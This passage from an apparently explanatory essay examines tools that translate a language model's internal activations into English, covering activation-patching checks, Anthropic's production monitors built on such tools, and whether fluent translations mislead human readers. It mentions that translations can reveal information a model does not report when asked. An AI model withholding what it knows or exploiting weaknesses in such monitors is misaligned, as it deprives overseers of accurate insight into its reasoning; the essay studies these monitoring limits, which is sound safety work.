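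Another check resembles activation patching. While Claude was writing a rhyming couplet, the translation of its activation at the end of the first line indicated that the second would end with "rabbit". Researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the translation, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time, which shows that the edited content can influence the output. Šekrst and Geld argue that such experiments don't establish whether the original activation was a plan, a belief or some other state with the same effect.

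Bazzani and Mossing found that translations can also contain information that a model does not report when asked. Qwen3-8B was usually better at identifying the native language of an essay's author from translations of its own activations than from the essay itself. But they also cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which translations gave no advantage over the transcript alone in predicting whether a change to the prompt would alter a model's behaviour. This is close to a simulation test and directly relevant to cases like the black square.

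According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards work that can help with safety within 18 months. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Does fluent text hide the errors?

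Lek and colleagues, Denamganaï, and Bazzani and Mossing all used models as readers, so their results don't show what people would notice. Denamganaï predicted that a fluent falsehood would be harder to reject than a mechanical change of one word. It was easier to reject, but the mechanical changes often left no clearly false claim to detect.

There are reasons to expect human readers to trust these translations too much. A paragraph of English seems to need no interpretation, unlike a grid of word fragments, from which the philosophy students hesitated to draw conclusions. Text added to charts has already made people feel they understood more, without evidence that they did. Developers' descriptions of the method may add to the problem. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, describes the method as turning "Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst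 and Geld note that press reports soon described it as revealing what models really think. They fear that a regulator could treat a translation as testimony, or the lack of one as proof of innocence, though they don't cite a case of this.

Sentences have one advantage over heat maps and grids because they make specific claims. Anyone who has the source text can see that "Kristopher Ellis" is wrong. The danger is greatest when readers have nothing to compare the text with, as with a claim about what a model intends.

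Removing false claims can also make a translation less useful. When Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims throughout training, the descriptions contained fewer of them but became vaguer and more hedged. For example, a text about a Korean language programme was described as an "academic event or presentation announcement". Applying the penalty only briefly at the end of training made claims about the text more accurate with little loss of detail.

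The black-square questions would make a good test of human readers because researchers know what caused each answer. Some people could read an accurate translation, and others a translation that gives a false cause. Each translation could be written as polished prose or as rough notes. Everyone would then predict whether the model would have given the same answer without the square. If polished prose hides errors, people who read the false translation should make more mistakes when it is polished than when it is in rough notes.
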